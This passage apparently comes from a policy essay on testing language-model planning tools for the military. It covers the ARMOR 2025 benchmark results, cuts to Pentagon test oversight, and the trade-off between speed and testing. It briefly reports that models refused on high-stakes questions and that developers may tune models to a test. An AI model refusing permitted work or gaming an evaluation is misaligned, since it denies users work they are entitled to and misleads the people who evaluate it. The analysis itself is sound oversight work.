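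Outside the United States, the British Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), deals with testing throughout an AI system's life. NATO's revised AI strategy, also from 2024, calls for an alliance-wide approach to testing that draws on a network of test centres. Both documents are about military AI in general, not planning tools specifically.

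Benchmarks are cheaper than exercises, and a new one, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), tests language models on military rules with 519 multiple-choice questions. Three families of language model wrote the questions from American documents on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, and people then checked them. One question is about the limits on an attack that is likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the attackers must take feasible precautions.

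The researchers tested 21 models. The best, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, averaged 95.4%, and the weakest averaged 81.1%. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33%. The models did worse at weighing competing values than at identifying facts. They rarely refused to answer, and even Qwen 3 Next, which refused most often, did so on only nine of the 519 questions. But Johns and colleagues point out that refusals tended to come on high-stakes questions, such as when forces may attack. Many of the models were small or old, because the researchers wanted some that could run on equipment in the field, and newer ones would probably score higher.

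*ARMOR 2025* helps catch models that get the law wrong, and Johns and colleagues suggest that procurement officers use it to screen models. They also say it leaves out long-range planning, coordination over several steps, deception and disrupted communications. A model could answer all 519 questions correctly and still send the brigade to a flooded bridge. It could make the same mistake after a perfect score on MilBench, an Army set of tests that measures knowledge of Army subjects.

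### US policy in 2025 and 2026

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate where they slow down experiments and the fielding of new systems (Department of War, 2026). A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The manual is a department rule, so the board could probably waive it, except where it repeats legal requirements. This power doesn't show that the board has waived a test for any planning tool.

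The strategy also sets the 30-day target for new models and makes it a "primary procurement criterion". It covers planning tools, since one of its seven priority projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Project leaders must report monthly on how fast they are deploying. The strategy calls for measures of "mission impact" and criteria for robust experiments, but it doesn't mention measuring how a system performs in unexpected situations.

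In a speech about the strategy, Hegseth said barriers in areas such as testing and contracting were "now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The Pentagon had already cut its independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Hegseth's May 2025 memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of deploying the best systems quickly. The order reduced the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026)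 cites a USNI News report that the office's budget would fall by 80%.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later found that the Pentagon had reversed part of the cut. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows authorised civilian posts falling from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rising to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees dropped from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. GAO also asked whether Congress needs explicit rules to ensure that the office oversees classified programmes and those on a faster track than major weapons. That question matters for planning tools, which are often secret and which the Pentagon wants quickly.

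*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was ending its public reports on weapons testing, which will make the results harder for outsiders to follow. The Pentagon said the cuts to its test office would save money, while critics warned of costly mistakes.

A second GAO report, from October 2026, covers how the Pentagon manages its AI projects. GAO surveyed officials from ten of the more than 300 projects for weapons and other tools, some of which support tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the system operationally. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring it after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent them all, and some were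 at an early stage. Still, the three uncertain answers are a poor sign, because monitoring is how a force would learn about failures that its tests didn't cover.

Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office that teaches the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo, and the director of the GAO review told reporters that they aren't formal instructions.

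None of these documents requires a planning tool that runs on a language model to pass a test like the one at the river. A commander or programme manager could still order such a test.

### Speed or testing first?

The Department of War argues that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This argument has considerable merit. Newer models are often much better planners, so a force that had spent two years testing GPT-3.5 would have ended up with a bad planner, however thorough the testing. Delay also does harm that no test of the tool measures, such as leaving staffs to go on planning slowly and badly without it. And soldiers who use a tool every day will run into failures that testers never imagined.

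The strategy also proposes to push out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". This could make brittleness harder to exploit, because an enemy who has spent months studying one version may find that its weakness is gone from the next. KataGo's history suggests that updates are only a partial defence, because variations on the old attack still beat the updated versions.

Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers should have been removed. A generative model changes constantly, so testing it once and then using it for years makes little sense. But they object that the Pentagon has removed old checks without building the capacity for new ones. A presidential memorandum signed on 5 June 2026 made the reliability of AI one of its four main aims, but they say it gave no office responsibility for this and directed no money to it. They also think that rushed testing may slow adoption,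 because soldiers stop using a tool that fails in ways nobody warned them about. The strategy's priority projects were due to give their first demonstrations in July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed this deadline, but they don't show that a lack of testing was the reason.

Learning through use works less well for planning tools than for administrative ones. If a tool loses a unit's paperwork, the unit will notice and complain. But in peacetime nobody is trying to defeat a staff's plans, so users can be satisfied with a planning tool for months without learning much about how it would perform against an enemy. The first clear feedback might come in a war, when many headquarters would be using the same model with the same fault.

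Some of the test would fit inside 30 days. Once someone has written 300 problems and a way to score them, the tool can work through them automatically, probably within a few days. Testers would have to keep adding new problems, because developers who see results every month may start to build for the test, even unintentionally. Trials with staffs and a red team take longer and could happen two or three times a year. Until a new model had completed those trials, staffs could use it for summaries and draft orders, and keep using the version already tested for courses of action.

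The harm from waiting also depends on the plan. A few more weeks of testing would matter little for a large plan that takes two years to write. A brigade already at war, using a tool the enemy has learned to beat, has a much better reason to take the new model early.
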